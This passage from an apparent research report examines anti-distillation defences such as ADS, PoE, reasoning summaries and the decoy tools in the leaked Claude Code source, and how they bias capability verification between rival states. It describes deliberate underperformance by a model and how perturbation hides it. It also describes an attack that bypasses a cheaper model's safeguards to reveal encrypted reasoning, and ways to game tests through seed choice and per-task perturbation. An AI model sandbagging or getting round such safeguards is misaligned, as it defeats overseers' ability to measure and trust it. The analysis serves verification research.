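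On MATH, the score stayed between 58.2% and 59.9% at every ADS setting, against 59.2% without a defence. The perturbation may have been weak in these runs, since the effect of a given λ depends on the proxy and the downstream loss, so the result doesn't establish that ADS has little effect on problems harder than those in GSM8K.

This explanation doesn't work for PoE, whose strength is the proxy's share of the mixture. Allouah and colleagues gave the proxy a larger share on MATH (0.75) than on GSM8K (0.65), yet the score fell less on MATH. Part of the reason may be that the teacher's responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and its ordinary traces are long. In one example about airplane seats, the undefended teacher finds the answer, checks it several times and breaks off in the middle of a calculation, apparently because it has reached the limit. PoE's traces were often much shorter. If more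 of them finished within the limit, that would have offset some of the damage, and a test with a higher limit would show a larger drop.

The shift can also vary on the same test. When Allouah and colleagues generated new GSM8K traces with a stronger PoE setting (0.70), the teacher scored 83.5%, higher than its score at 0.65. They warn against treating this as a repeat of the main experiment, but it suggests that a correction from one run could be wrong by a point or two in the next.

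Other defences affect scores differently. At their strongest settings, ADS and CALA both left the teacher at about 65% on GSM8K, but on MATH the teacher scored 59.9% under ADS and 45.6% under CALA. Under Ngo and Chattopadhyay's steering, the teacher's score depended on the randomly chosen style, so the shift would vary from one response to the next. Ma and colleagues found that trace rewriting raised the MMLU-Pro score, while ADS and DOGe lowered it. Without knowing which defence was in use, B could not even assume that the true score was higher than the measured one.

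The clean score also needs a precise definition. At its weakest setting, CALA appeared to raise the teacher's score by about 2 points on both MATH and MMLU. Dao and colleagues ran CALA at a temperature of 0.5 and the undefended teacher at 0.9, so the gain may have come from less random sampling. Unless A and B agree on the temperature and length limit in advance, they could disagree about the size of the shift even if both have all the data.

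Results on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, are too noisy to show whether ADS lowers scores. The undefended teacher scored between 32.0% and 40.3% at four temperatures, with no steady trend, and the ADS scores all fell within that range. Guessing would give 25%, so a defence had little room to lower the score.

### How answer forcing can hide damage

All of these experiments used answer forcing. When the trace ends, a program prompts the teacher for a boxed final answer, and the grader reads only the boxed answer.

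Researchers use answer forcing so that a correct solution doesn't fail just because the teacher put its answer in the wrong format or ran out of space. But it also supplies answers for traces that would otherwise have none. Dao and colleagues show an ADS trace that correctly works out the cost of jello for a party and then repeats Chinese characters about 900 times. A user would receive a response that ends in nonsense, and a grader looking for a boxed answer would find none. With answer forcing, the teacher writes "15" in the box and gets full marks.

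It can even produce an answer without any visible reasoning. In one CALA example, the trace is about 1,000 blank lines followed by a forced answer of 20. That answer is wrong, but the teacher might have guessed correctly on an easier question.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the undefended teacher gets 87 of 100 problems right with answer forcing, including 2 it would not have finished unaided. The defended teacher gets 82 right, including 20 it would not have finished. The defense would then lower the score by 5 points with answer forcing and by 23 points without it, from 85 to 62.

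Answer forcing could also make the defence look worse than it is. If the undefended teacher's long traces hit the length limit more often than the defended teacher's, answer forcing would raise the clean score more. Finding out which way the bias runs would require scoring the same traces with and without answer forcing. Savani and colleagues' appendices give no scores without it, and Allouah and colleagues, Dao and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all adopted the method. The published shifts therefore measure changes in how often the teacher gives the right answer when prompted for one, which may differ from changes in how often its ordinary output is right.

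### How readable the transcripts remain

B may also want to read the transcripts, and accuracy does not measure whether they are fit to read. Three groups of results address this: an automated test of whether a reader could check the reasoning, an automated test of the language, and a manual audit.

Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate traces from 1 to 5 according to whether a human could identify each step, see why it was relevant and check it. They told it to treat long and short traces equally. PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both GSM8K and MATH, and came much closer to the undefended teacher.

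To check the model's ratings, human raters scored 30 traces, ten from each kind of teacher, without being told which teacher had written which. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's κ, was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the model's rating differed from the human one by 0.4 points. This is good agreement, but some of it must have been easy to achieve. For example, one ADS trace does little more than repeat the question and the word "raid", and any two readers would give it a low rating. The check is weaker evidence of whether the model would detect a single false step in an otherwise clear solution.

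Dao and colleagues instead measured fluency by having GPT-4o mini rate 100 traces at each setting on a scale from 1 to 100, regardless of whether the mathematics was right. These are the average ratings for the same ADS runs as in the table of scores above.

| ADS setting | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Weakest | 96.5 | 85.7 | 87.7 |
| Second | 89.8 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
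| Third | 69.7 | 86.4 | 70.7 |
| Strongest | 47.8 | 85.2 | 42.5 |

On MMLU, the strongest setting lowered the score by less than 8 points but halved fluency. An evaluator who saw only the score could not tell how much the text had deteriorated. On MATH, fluency stayed almost the same at all four settings, which fits the suggestion that the perturbation was weak there.

The average of 69.7 could reflect a mix of good traces and ruined ones, because the rating instructions gave at most 24 points to any trace that contained another language or severe repetition. If ruined traces averaged 12 points and the rest 97, about a third of the traces were ruined. CALA did better, averaging 85.6 on GSM8K at its strongest setting. But Dao and colleagues designed both CALA and the rating instructions, which penalise the faults they criticise in ADS.

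### How often the reasoning is valid

Fluent text can contain bad reasoning, so Dao and colleagues also checked traces by hand. For each of 50 GSM8K problems, they took one trace from ADS and one from CALA, at settings where the teacher scored about 79%. They shuffled the traces and hid which method had produced each one. They counted a trace as strictly valid only if every important step was correct, the answer followed from the steps, and the working was complete enough to verify.

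| Method | Correct answers | Strictly valid traces | Correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALA | 42 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 6 of 42 |
| ADS | 40 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 9 of 40 |

Both methods gave valid traces on 25 problems, and neither did on 8. CALA alone gave a valid trace on 11 problems, and ADS alone on 6. If the methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Dao and colleagues do not claim that CALA's reasoning is better.

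The last column matters more to an evaluator than the comparison does. Under ADS, 9 of the 40 correct answers, or 22%, came with reasoning that failed the audit. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 38%. The audit also left out the undefended teacher, which must sometimes reach correct answers by invalid steps too, so it cannot show how many of the failures the perturbation caused.

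The fluency ratings and the audit measure different kinds of damage. In one ADS trace about the thickness of four books, nearly every line ends in a meaningless word such as "pistotik", but the arithmetic is correct throughout, and a patient reader could still check it. Another ADS trace, about a girl who will be 16 in 12 years, uses 16 as her current age, a misreading that could occur just as easily in a fluent trace.

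### What a reader could still learn about the model

Dao and colleagues call it "anti-distillation hacking" when a defended model keeps its answers correct but makes its reasoning incoherent. How much this harms an audit depends on which part of the reasoning is incoherent. Hartman and colleagues show ADS traces that begin sensibly and then repeat a single character, or that have random tokens near the end. If the solution is already complete by then, the reader loses little.

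Other traces don't contain a full solution. Savani and colleagues give an example in which 6 jaguars each eat 5 snakes a day, each snake eats 3 birds, and each bird eats 12 beetles. The ADS trace includes fragments of Chinese and strings of nonsense. It works out that the jaguars eat 30 snakes and sets up the multiplication for the birds, but never finishes it. The forced answer, 1,080 beetles, is still correct. The model must have done the remaining arithmetic without writing it down, so a reader can't see how it reached the answer. This setting was far too strong for practical use, since the teacher solved only 28% of problems.

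Even clear transcripts may misrepresent how the model usually solves problems. Allouah and colleagues noticed that PoE sometimes solved a problem differently from the undefended teacher. On one problem about an unknown function, the undefended and ADS traces first derived a general formula, while the PoE trace substituted two numbers and got the answer immediately. PoE also removed most of the hesitation, backtracking and repeated checking. Such a trace deserves its high readability rating, but A's model did not produce it alone.

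B may care how A's model approached a task. If the model failed at a cyberattack but found the key weakness, B might conclude that it could succeed with better tools or more attempts. A trace that becomes repetitive halfway through would hide that ability, and B could not tell whether the repetition came from the model's own limits or from the perturbation.

Deliberate underperformance would be even harder to detect. An inspector might look for a model that abandons a correct approach for no reason, makes an uncharacteristic mistake or claims to be unable to help, but perturbation can produce all of these signs in a model that is not underperforming on purpose. In one of Savani and colleagues' ADS traces, at a setting where the teacher still scored 70.8%, the model starts with nonsense, claims it is not designed to help with sales calculations, and then does the calculation correctly. In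 a milder trace, it writes "1000 minus 95" where the sum called for 100, and immediately corrects the mistake.

Invented figures can illustrate how this would weaken the evidence. Suppose an honest model abandons a correct approach in 2% of traces, and a model that is underperforming on purpose does so in 20%. Each such trace is ten times as likely to come from the second model. If a perturbation independently causes the same behaviour in 30% of all traces, the rates rise to about 31% and 44%, and the ratio falls from 10 to 1.4. B would need far more transcripts to reach the same confidence, and each extra transcript would give it more training data.

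A weaker perturbation would avoid most of this damage. At the weakest ADS setting, the score and fluency on GSM8K were nearly the same as without a defence, but that setting gave no protection in Dao and colleagues' experiments.

### Long and dangerous tasks

Savani et al., Allouah et al. and Dao et al. tested their defences on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A verification evaluation would be more likely to test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or work as an agent, taking many actions and responding to their results. There are several reasons to expect scores on such tasks to shift differently.

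Small losses in accuracy can compound over tasks with many steps. Suppose that a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that the model is as reliable at each step as it is on one GSM8K problem. Given Allouah and colleagues' figures for ADS, the undefended model would complete the task 25% of the time (0.872 to the tenth power) and the defended model 14%. With twenty steps, the rates would be 6.5% and 1.9%, so a 5-point drop on single problems would reduce the measured success rate by more than two thirds.

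Longer outputs are also more likely to fall into repetition. If 10% of 1,000-token traces fell into a loop, and the risk per token stayed constant, 88% of 20,000-token outputs would contain a loop. A loop could use up the model's remaining tokens, and any nonsense it left would stay in the text the model used to choose its next action.

These calculations may be too pessimistic, because they assume that the model never recovers. An agent often gets feedback, such as an error message after a faulty command, and can try again. New text from outside might also break a loop. An ADS penalty might hardly affect a cyberattack score unless A had computed the penalty from cyberattack tasks.

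Answer forcing would not help on tasks like cyberattacks. A stray word in a mathematics trace is harmless if the boxed number is right, but a computer executes an attack's commands exactly as the model wrote them, so one wrong word can make the whole attempt fail.

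## What deployed systems and outside evaluators show

There is good evidence that companies selling access to AI models withhold some outputs and replace others with summaries. They could also poison outputs, as ADS does, by altering them so that a student model trained on them performs worse. The evidence for poisoning comes from leaked code that Anthropic may never have switched on for its customers.

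### Withholding probabilities, prefilling and whole subjects

Providers once commonly released token probabilities along with the text. Libon and colleagues report that many have since restricted them because outsiders could use them to extract a model, and that few deployed models still return them. Without probabilities, some evaluations require more queries. If a model answers a multiple-choice question directly and gives the right option a probability of 0.30, an evaluator who receives probabilities can read this from one query. An evaluator who receives only text could ask 100 times and still have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator without probabilities also can't use importance sampling to correct a perturbed score.

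Anthropic removed prefilling, which Libon and colleagues had used to weaken ADS, from its newer models. They take the removal as a sign that providers see such features as a security matter. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as stopping users from prefilling an answer to get round a refusal. Without prefilling, evaluators also could not use answer forcing. They would have to ask for the final answer in a new message, which might give a different score.

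A provider can also make its model refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Anthropic's safeguards stop its Claude Fable 5 model from answering cybersecurity queries. According to Javaheri and colleagues, who cite Anthropic, these safeguards foiled a rival company's attempt to use Fable to improve its own model's cyber skills. This is probably the illicit distillation case mentioned in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says that case was the only one in the report to involve Fable or Mythos-class models. If the account is right, the refusals worked, but this is a single case reported by the company that built the safeguards.

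The same safeguards would make a verification evaluation greatly understate a model's capabilities. If state A's model could complete 40% of state B's cyberattack tasks but refused nine requests out of ten, it would score about 4%. Refusals are at least easy to see and count, so B would know to ask for a test with the safeguards removed. But that test would produce the outputs that A most wants to protect.

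### Summaries in place of reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies with reasoning models typically obscure the full reasoning from users. When Javaheri and colleagues queried Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, all three services returned a summary of the reasoning, followed by the model's unaltered final answer.

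Hindering distillation is only one reason to summarise. Libon and colleagues say summarising also reduces delays, and Javaheri and colleagues mention reports that it prevents models from revealing memorised passwords and access keys.

Summarising a model's reasoning doesn't change its score on a test that grades final answers, because the model still reasons in full before it answers and the summary changes only what the reader sees. In this respect, summarising is much better suited to evaluations than ADS, which changes the text the model itself reasons from.

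Summarising the reasoning is worse for an audit, because the evaluator reads text that the tested model did not reason with. Javaheri and colleagues found that Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest, while Gemini's contained many human-sounding expressions and a lot of checking. An evaluator who used these summaries to compare how often the models check their work would partly be comparing the summarisers. A summary might also leave out that a model abandoned a correct approach for no reason, and an evaluator looking for secrets the model had memorised could miss them.

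Summaries give imperfect protection because a student model can learn from them once another model has filled in the missing steps. The hidden reasoning has also leaked more directly. A service may send the user an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with the answer, which the user returns with the next message so the model can continue from it. Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack by Panfilov and colleagues that sends this encrypted copy to a cheaper model from the same family, bypasses that model's safeguards, and has it print the reasoning word for word.

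Javaheri and colleagues used a variant of the attack to obtain full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They could not use it on Gemini, where the weakness had already been fixed. They told all three companies about their results before publishing. In an agreement between states, A should therefore not let B keep encrypted transcripts if B can also query a model that can decrypt them.

### Fake tools in the Claude Code leak

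In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging a release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code that ran on users' computers, but not the model's weights.

Techzine's *Claude Code leak exposes many of Anthropic's secrets* describes a setting in Claude Code called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC, which is meant to poison other laboratories' training data with fake tools. An agent such as Claude Code receives a list of tool definitions describing the actions it can take, such as reading a file or running a program. alex000kim (2026), a developer who read the code, explains that the setting makes the program ask Anthropic's server to add decoy definitions to the model's instructions. A student model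 trained on recordings of such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to know whether the server has ever added the fake tools. It does so only if four conditions hold, one of which is a switch that Anthropic controls remotely. The switch is off by default in the code quoted on jamesheal, a personal blog. Anthropic's statement to Nolan was about the leak and did not mention the fake tools.

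A second feature in the code summarises the model's text between tool calls. The server returns the summary with a cryptographic signature that lets it restore the original text on later turns. According to alex000kim, this feature ran only for Anthropic's own staff. Libon and colleagues cite both features as defences that providers have deployed, but the code supports only the weaker claim that Anthropic built them.

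It is also unclear how well the fake tools would work. The server adds them after the request has left the user's computer, so someone recording the traffic would see only their effect on the model's replies, not their definitions. If the model ignored the fake tools, the recordings would be nearly normal. Techzine writes that third parties end up worse off if they train on Claude Code, but neither Techzine nor alex000kim describes a test that trained a student model on such data.

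A distiller could also easily avoid the decoys by deleting the relevant field from each request, changing one setting on its own computer, or reaching the model through another company's service. In alex000kim's estimate, anyone serious about distillation would find these workarounds after about an hour of reading the code.

An evaluator might be less likely to notice. A tested agent that called a nonexistent tool would waste a step and might fail the task. The decoys applied only to sessions in Claude Code's command-line program, so one evaluator using that program and another using Anthropic's developer kit could get different scores for the same model without knowing why.

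Providers have a commercial reason to avoid stronger poisoning. Javaheri and colleagues expect that providers would reject even a 10% relative loss of accuracy, because customers would move to a competitor whose model was better, even if less well defended. In its February 2026 account of distillation attacks, Anthropic said it was still developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation. A state that submitted its model for testing would have no customers to lose, so the absence of poisoning in commercial products doesn't mean that such a state would refrain from it.

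### The scale of alleged copying

In the same account, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
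| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

A thorough evaluation could collect as many responses as the smallest of these campaigns, which Anthropic considers an attack. If B set 5,000 tasks and asked for 50 answers to each, to detect skills that appear only occasionally, it would receive 250,000 responses. This total is not directly comparable to the campaign's, because 50 answers to one task teach a student less than answers to 50 different tasks.

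Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The laboratories reached Claude through services that resell access, since Anthropic does not sell it in China. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

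If Anthropic's account is accurate, these companies distilled more actively than the distillers in most published experiments, which only save what the model writes. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This puts a new reasoning trace in the visible answer, which is not summarised. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's hidden traces. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

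DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. ADS would do little to prevent this, because a grade can be useful even if the explanation that comes with it is nonsense. B could do the same in an evaluation by including tasks that ask A's model to grade the work of B's model. Most limits on answer length would not help A, because a grade out of ten is already very short.

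Other American sources make similar accusations. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically, according to Just Security. Libon and colleagues add that, in OpenAI's account, DeepSeek hid the origin of its queries by sending them through third parties. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo in April 2026 about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

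On September 8, 2026, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claim that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

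PC Gamer reports that China's embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander". Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek had already rebutted earlier allegations, made after it released R1 in early 2025.

The accusations are not fully independent. Anthropic says it shares technical evidence with the authorities and other AI companies, so several accusations may rest partly on the same evidence. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that rivals' progress would look less impressive if people knew how much of it came from copying. These positions give the company a reason to emphasise the problem, but its account may still be accurate.

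### Whether the restrictions reduced copying

The number of exchanges measures how much text the distillers collected, not how much their models improved. To measure the effect of summarising, someone would have to train one copy of a student model on summaries and another on full traces, then compare them. Outsiders can't do this with a company's secret training run. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside these companies knows what methods they use after collecting the data.

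Providers also use several defences at once. Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning, bans accounts, looks for suspicious traffic patterns, verifies some customers' identities and shares information with competitors. If a rival's next model were weaker than expected, any of these defences could be the cause, as could a shortage of chips. The campaigns Anthropic describes show that its defences did not prevent large-scale collection, but not how much more useful the collected text would have been without summaries.

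A company can run the missing comparison on its own models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a distillation test, but Javaheri and colleagues say the test measured the student immediately after distillation, without further reinforcement learning. Such a test can overstate a defence's effect. In their own experiments with a Qwen student, later reinforcement learning removed the damage done by low and mild ADS perturbation.

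### Obstacles for outside evaluators

Measures against distillation can also hinder evaluators. According to the Frontier Model Forum, distillers obtain a model's reasoning by asking it to show its working on hard scientific problems, to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning, or to explain in full how it graded an answer. Evaluators have good reasons to make the same requests, and the Forum accepts that this overlap makes distillation hard to detect.

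Anthropic has systems to detect attempts to draw out a model's reasoning, as well as many similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. A large capability test can produce much the same pattern of prompts. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on security research and education accounts, because distillers often posed as such users. An independent researcher with an ordinary account may therefore have more trouble studying a model's reasoning than one who has an agreement with the company.

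A company could avoid this conflict by letting selected evaluators who are not building a competing model read the raw reasoning. The company could then control what they took away and published, so it would have less need to damage the text they read.

To adapt this arrangement, two rival states, A and B, would need an inspector acceptable to both, who could read A's transcripts and report to B. B might not trust an evaluator whom A had chosen, and A would not want B's own officials to read its model's raw reasoning.

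## Evaluation designs that separate the score from the released text

A program in an enclave could grade one version of the model's outputs and give B another version, or no text at all. Researchers have built enclaves that grade a model and release only its score. None of these researchers appears to have combined this with output perturbation, so most of the analysis below is inference from evidence about each part separately.

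### A test with a limit of 20%

Suppose an agreement bars A from deploying any model that can solve more than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and B tests A's model on 400 of them. The model solves 88 tasks (22%) with clean outputs and 68 (17%) with perturbed outputs, so B would find a violation only if it tested the model with clean outputs.

Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The 5-point shift is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. B would not know about the shift if it received only the perturbed score.

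Neither score is conclusive alone, since 22% is only one standard error above the limit. With 1,700 tasks, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and the clean score would be two standard errors above the limit. But if the outputs were perturbed, a larger test would make B more confident of the wrong verdict, because the score would still be about 17%, now more than three standard errors below the limit.

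The 5-point shift is invented. ADS did lower the teacher's GSM8K score by 5 points in Allouah and colleagues' main comparison, but this was a loss of only about 6% of its correct answers. Losing 6% of 88 successes would leave the score at 20.75%, still above the limit. The loss could be much larger on long tasks, where small errors compound.

B could treat a perturbed score above the limit as a breach and one below it as unresolved. This rule works only for defences that lower scores, and trace rewriting sometimes raised them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifying state with ambiguous results could ask for clarification, investigate further, or demand a more intrusive check on a narrow point. Here, the narrow check would be to grade clean outputs from the same 400 tasks.

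The table compares ways of organising the test to avoid this problem.

| Design | What B must trust | What B could copy | What B could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade clean outputs, release only the score | The enclave and the grader | Almost nothing | The grading code, but not the answers |
| Grade clean outputs, release altered transcripts | The enclave and the grader | Whatever an adaptive distiller can recover | Some final answers, if A edits the graded text |
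| Alter the outputs, then grade and release them | That the perturbation has little effect on the score | Whatever an adaptive distiller can recover | Every mark |
| Grade altered outputs, and a random subset clean as well | That A treats the subset like the other tasks | Whatever an adaptive distiller can recover | Every mark, and roughly how far the score shifted |
| Alter outputs only for suspected distillers | A's method of detecting them | Everything, if A's detector misses B | Very little, because B doesn't know which answers A altered |

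### Grading clean outputs

The perturbation cannot affect the score if the enclave grades clean outputs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Its enclave runs the test, produces a single result, and signs that result together with hashes of the model, the grading code and the test data. B could use the signature to confirm that a score of 22% came from A's declared weights and the agreed grader.

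Releasing only the score also protects A from tasks it cannot see. Baker and colleagues point out that B might write tasks meant to extract secrets, but that a pass-or-fail result can carry very little information out of the enclave. The approved program can also prevent B's tests from reading individual weights.

Both states would have to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the chip's manufacturer and the computer's operator collude. Rival states may not find this reassuring, because one of them might control both companies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But every enclave would hold a copy of the weights, so breaking any one would expose the model. Baker and colleagues, who also doubt the security of existing enclaves, propose small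 computing clusters that both states would secure physically, but these have not been built yet.

The score also applies only to the version of the model that the enclave runs. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave had too little memory for the full Llama 3.1 model, so they ran a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a few points below the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Trask and colleagues ran their proprietary model on one H100 processor, and name enclaves that span many processors as the next step. A's strongest model would probably need such an enclave.

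B cannot read the answers, so it also has to trust the grader. This is a small concern if a task has a mechanical test, such as whether an attack program gains access to a protected file, but a larger one if another language model has to judge a written plan. If the grader missed 9 of the 88 successes, the score would fall to 19.75%, just below the limit, even without any perturbation.

B could test the grader beforehand on answers from its own models, which it can read in full. The enclave could also release a random sample of the answers that the grader marked as failures. Failures are safer for A to reveal than successes, although a failed attack may still contain useful steps. If 9 of 321 marked failures were grading mistakes, B would have a 44% chance of finding at least one by reading 20 answers, and a 97% chance by reading 100.

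A could instead offer altered transcripts alongside the clean score. ADS, PoE and steering act while the model is writing, so the enclave would have to run the model again to produce the altered transcripts. B would then read attempts that the grader never marked, and some of these would fail tasks that the clean attempts had passed. Trace rewriting and sentence deletion suit this design better, because they can start from the graded answer and keep its final result. They are of little use if that result is a program, because the program is what A wants to protect.

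The enclave could also publish a hash of every clean answer and keep the answers encrypted. If B disputed the score, a neutral inspector could decrypt a few answers and use the hashes to confirm that they were the originals. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol already provides signed hashes of individual prompts and responses for people who use a model after its audit, so applying them to the test answers should be a modest extension. Clean grading with this kind of limited inspection seems the best design, because it gives B an unbiased score and some means of checking it, but little text to copy.

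### Grading the altered text

If the enclave grades the same altered text that it releases, B can check every mark, but the score then measures the altered model. The states could at least keep this bias from changing during the test by fixing the settings before B's tasks enter the enclave. The settings to fix are the perturbation code, the proxy, the downstream loss, the perturbation strength, the temperature and the random seed, which determines all the random draws. The enclave could then include a hash of the settings in its attestation.

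Such evaluations would also need a rule for responses with no final answer. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay ran ADS on their Gemma teacher, 19.5% of its responses had none. A grader can fail these responses or prompt the model for an answer, and this choice could change the score by more than the rest of the perturbation does.

If A could vary the strength of the perturbation from task to task, it could lower its own score and call the loss a side effect. Suppose 60 of the model's 88 successes come from 100 tasks about finding flaws in software. Halving the success rate on those tasks alone would cut the total to 58 out of 400, or 14.5%. The other 300 transcripts would be unperturbed, so the average strength would look mild. A would not have to see the tasks in advance, because a short rule in its code could raise the strength whenever a prompt mentioned certain technical terms.

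Zero-knowledge proofs establish that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, so using them in an audit would protect A's weights. But according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), two proposals for auditing models with such proofs assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit. Under these proposals, A could see B's tasks and tune its perturbation to them more precisely.

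If A could choose the seed freely, it could repeat the test and submit the lowest score. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best one. A state trying to stay under a limit would instead submit its lowest score. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of 20 would be about 2.8 points below the average, so a clean score of 22% could become 19.2%. A and B could prevent this by each supplying part of the seed after fixing the other settings. They should also count every run, including any that stop early, because the party that launches the enclave can switch it off.

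Even fixed settings can be chosen to lower a score. Both a state that wanted a low score and one that sincerely wanted to protect its model's skill at cyberattack would compute the downstream loss from cyberattack tasks, so B could not infer A's motive from the choice. Libon and colleagues warn that vague claims about a defence can create "a false sense of security" when a company uses the defence to justify regulatory compliance. An agreement could require A to specify which distiller it wants to stop and to show that its chosen perturbation hinders that distiller.

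B would want to inspect the settings before accepting them, but seeing them would also help B copy the model. A distiller who knew A's proxy and loss could compute the penalty for each token and favour the least damaged text. A could show the settings to a neutral inspector and give B only the hash, but then B would have to trust the inspector's judgement of how far the settings would move the score.

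### Rerunning the model to check the settings

If B doubts the enclave, someone can check afterwards whether the model followed its declared settings. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every token's score and taking the highest total. A checker with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so it can run the model over the finished text and work out which token should have come next at each position. In the paper's experiments, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Most of the mismatches arose because processors round numbers slightly differently.

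For each token in the transcript, the tool measures how far its total falls short of the highest one:

$$\delta = \big(\ell_{\hat t}+\tau\,g_{\hat t}\big)-\big(\ell_{t^*}+\tau\,g_{t^*}\big)$$

Here $t^*$ is the token in the transcript, $\hat t$ is the token the checker expected, $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the seeded random number and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. Adding each score to its random number gives 2.1 and 2.4, so the checker expects the second token. If the transcript contains the first, the gap is 0.3. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, while a different model or sampling rule causes more and larger ones.

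On two models with 8 billion parameters, the tool detected a wrong seed or 4-bit weights within 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, took at most a few thousand. Small changes were harder to detect in a larger model when the checker had to allow for several types of processor. A test with 400 tasks would normally provide enough text to detect a perturbation applied to all of them, but one applied to only a few could be much harder to find.

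Karvonen and colleagues did not test the tool on ADS, although they expect the approach to work for other sampling rules. A checker could rerun both the teacher and the proxy, but rounding would probably cause more mismatches because ADS divides a small difference between log-probabilities by 0.02. At a perturbation strength of 0.1, an error in one of those log-probabilities would be multiplied by five in the token's total.

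Running the check requires the weights, so B could not do it alone, but a neutral inspector or a jointly secured cluster could. Checking takes less time than generating the text because a model reads three to five times faster than it writes. The inspector should wait until after the test to choose which transcripts to check, because otherwise A could follow the declared settings only for those.

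A mismatch could come from a bug instead of cheating. A bug in Anthropic's service once stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens, and nobody noticed for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues report that the models put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, among other errors. ADS can leave similar fragments in a transcript, so B could mistake a bug for a perturbation, and A could claim a bug to hide a perturbation it hadn't declared.

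### Grading some tasks both ways

A could agree to clean grading on only a random subset of tasks, which would let B estimate the score shift and correct for it. Suppose the enclave grades all 400 tasks on altered outputs and 100 of them on clean outputs too. If 10% of tasks pass only with clean outputs and 5% pass only with altered ones, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.9 points. The standard error would be 4.1 points using the 100 clean grades alone, so the altered answers to the other 300 tasks improve precision very little. Grading all 400 tasks on clean outputs would reduce it to 2.1 points.

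If a program in the enclave can grade 100 clean answers, it can usually grade 400. Grading more answers takes more computing time but reveals no more text to B, so A doesn't need to limit the number to 100 to protect its model.

Grading only a subset makes more sense if people have to mark the answers. A might let a neutral inspector read clean answers to 50 or 100 tasks while B's staff marked altered answers to the full set. Using a subset could also save money if the model had to work for many hours on each task. In either case, A's perturbation code must not be able to detect which tasks are in the subset.

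### Altering outputs only for suspected distillers

A company has good reason to prefer selective perturbation because it leaves ordinary customers' answers unchanged. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's version, a detector examines each query along with information such as the user's identity and the time. The service then secretly steers the answers it gives suspected distillers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a working detector and do not build one.

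A already knows that B may want to copy its model. If A's detector flags B, A will alter every answer in a way that B has not approved. If the detector exempts B, A gets no protection.

A detector that flagged only some of B's tasks could bias the score and still fail to protect the model. Steering clearly harmed Ngo and Chattopadhyay's students only when it affected at least 75% of their training responses, so A would have to steer about 300 of its 400 answers. If a perturbation lowered the score by 5 points when applied to every answer, applying it to a random half would lower the score from 22% to 19.5%. The model would appear to comply, and B could still learn about as much from the transcripts. Steering itself might shift the score less than this, since it had little effect on the teacher's accuracy in their tests.

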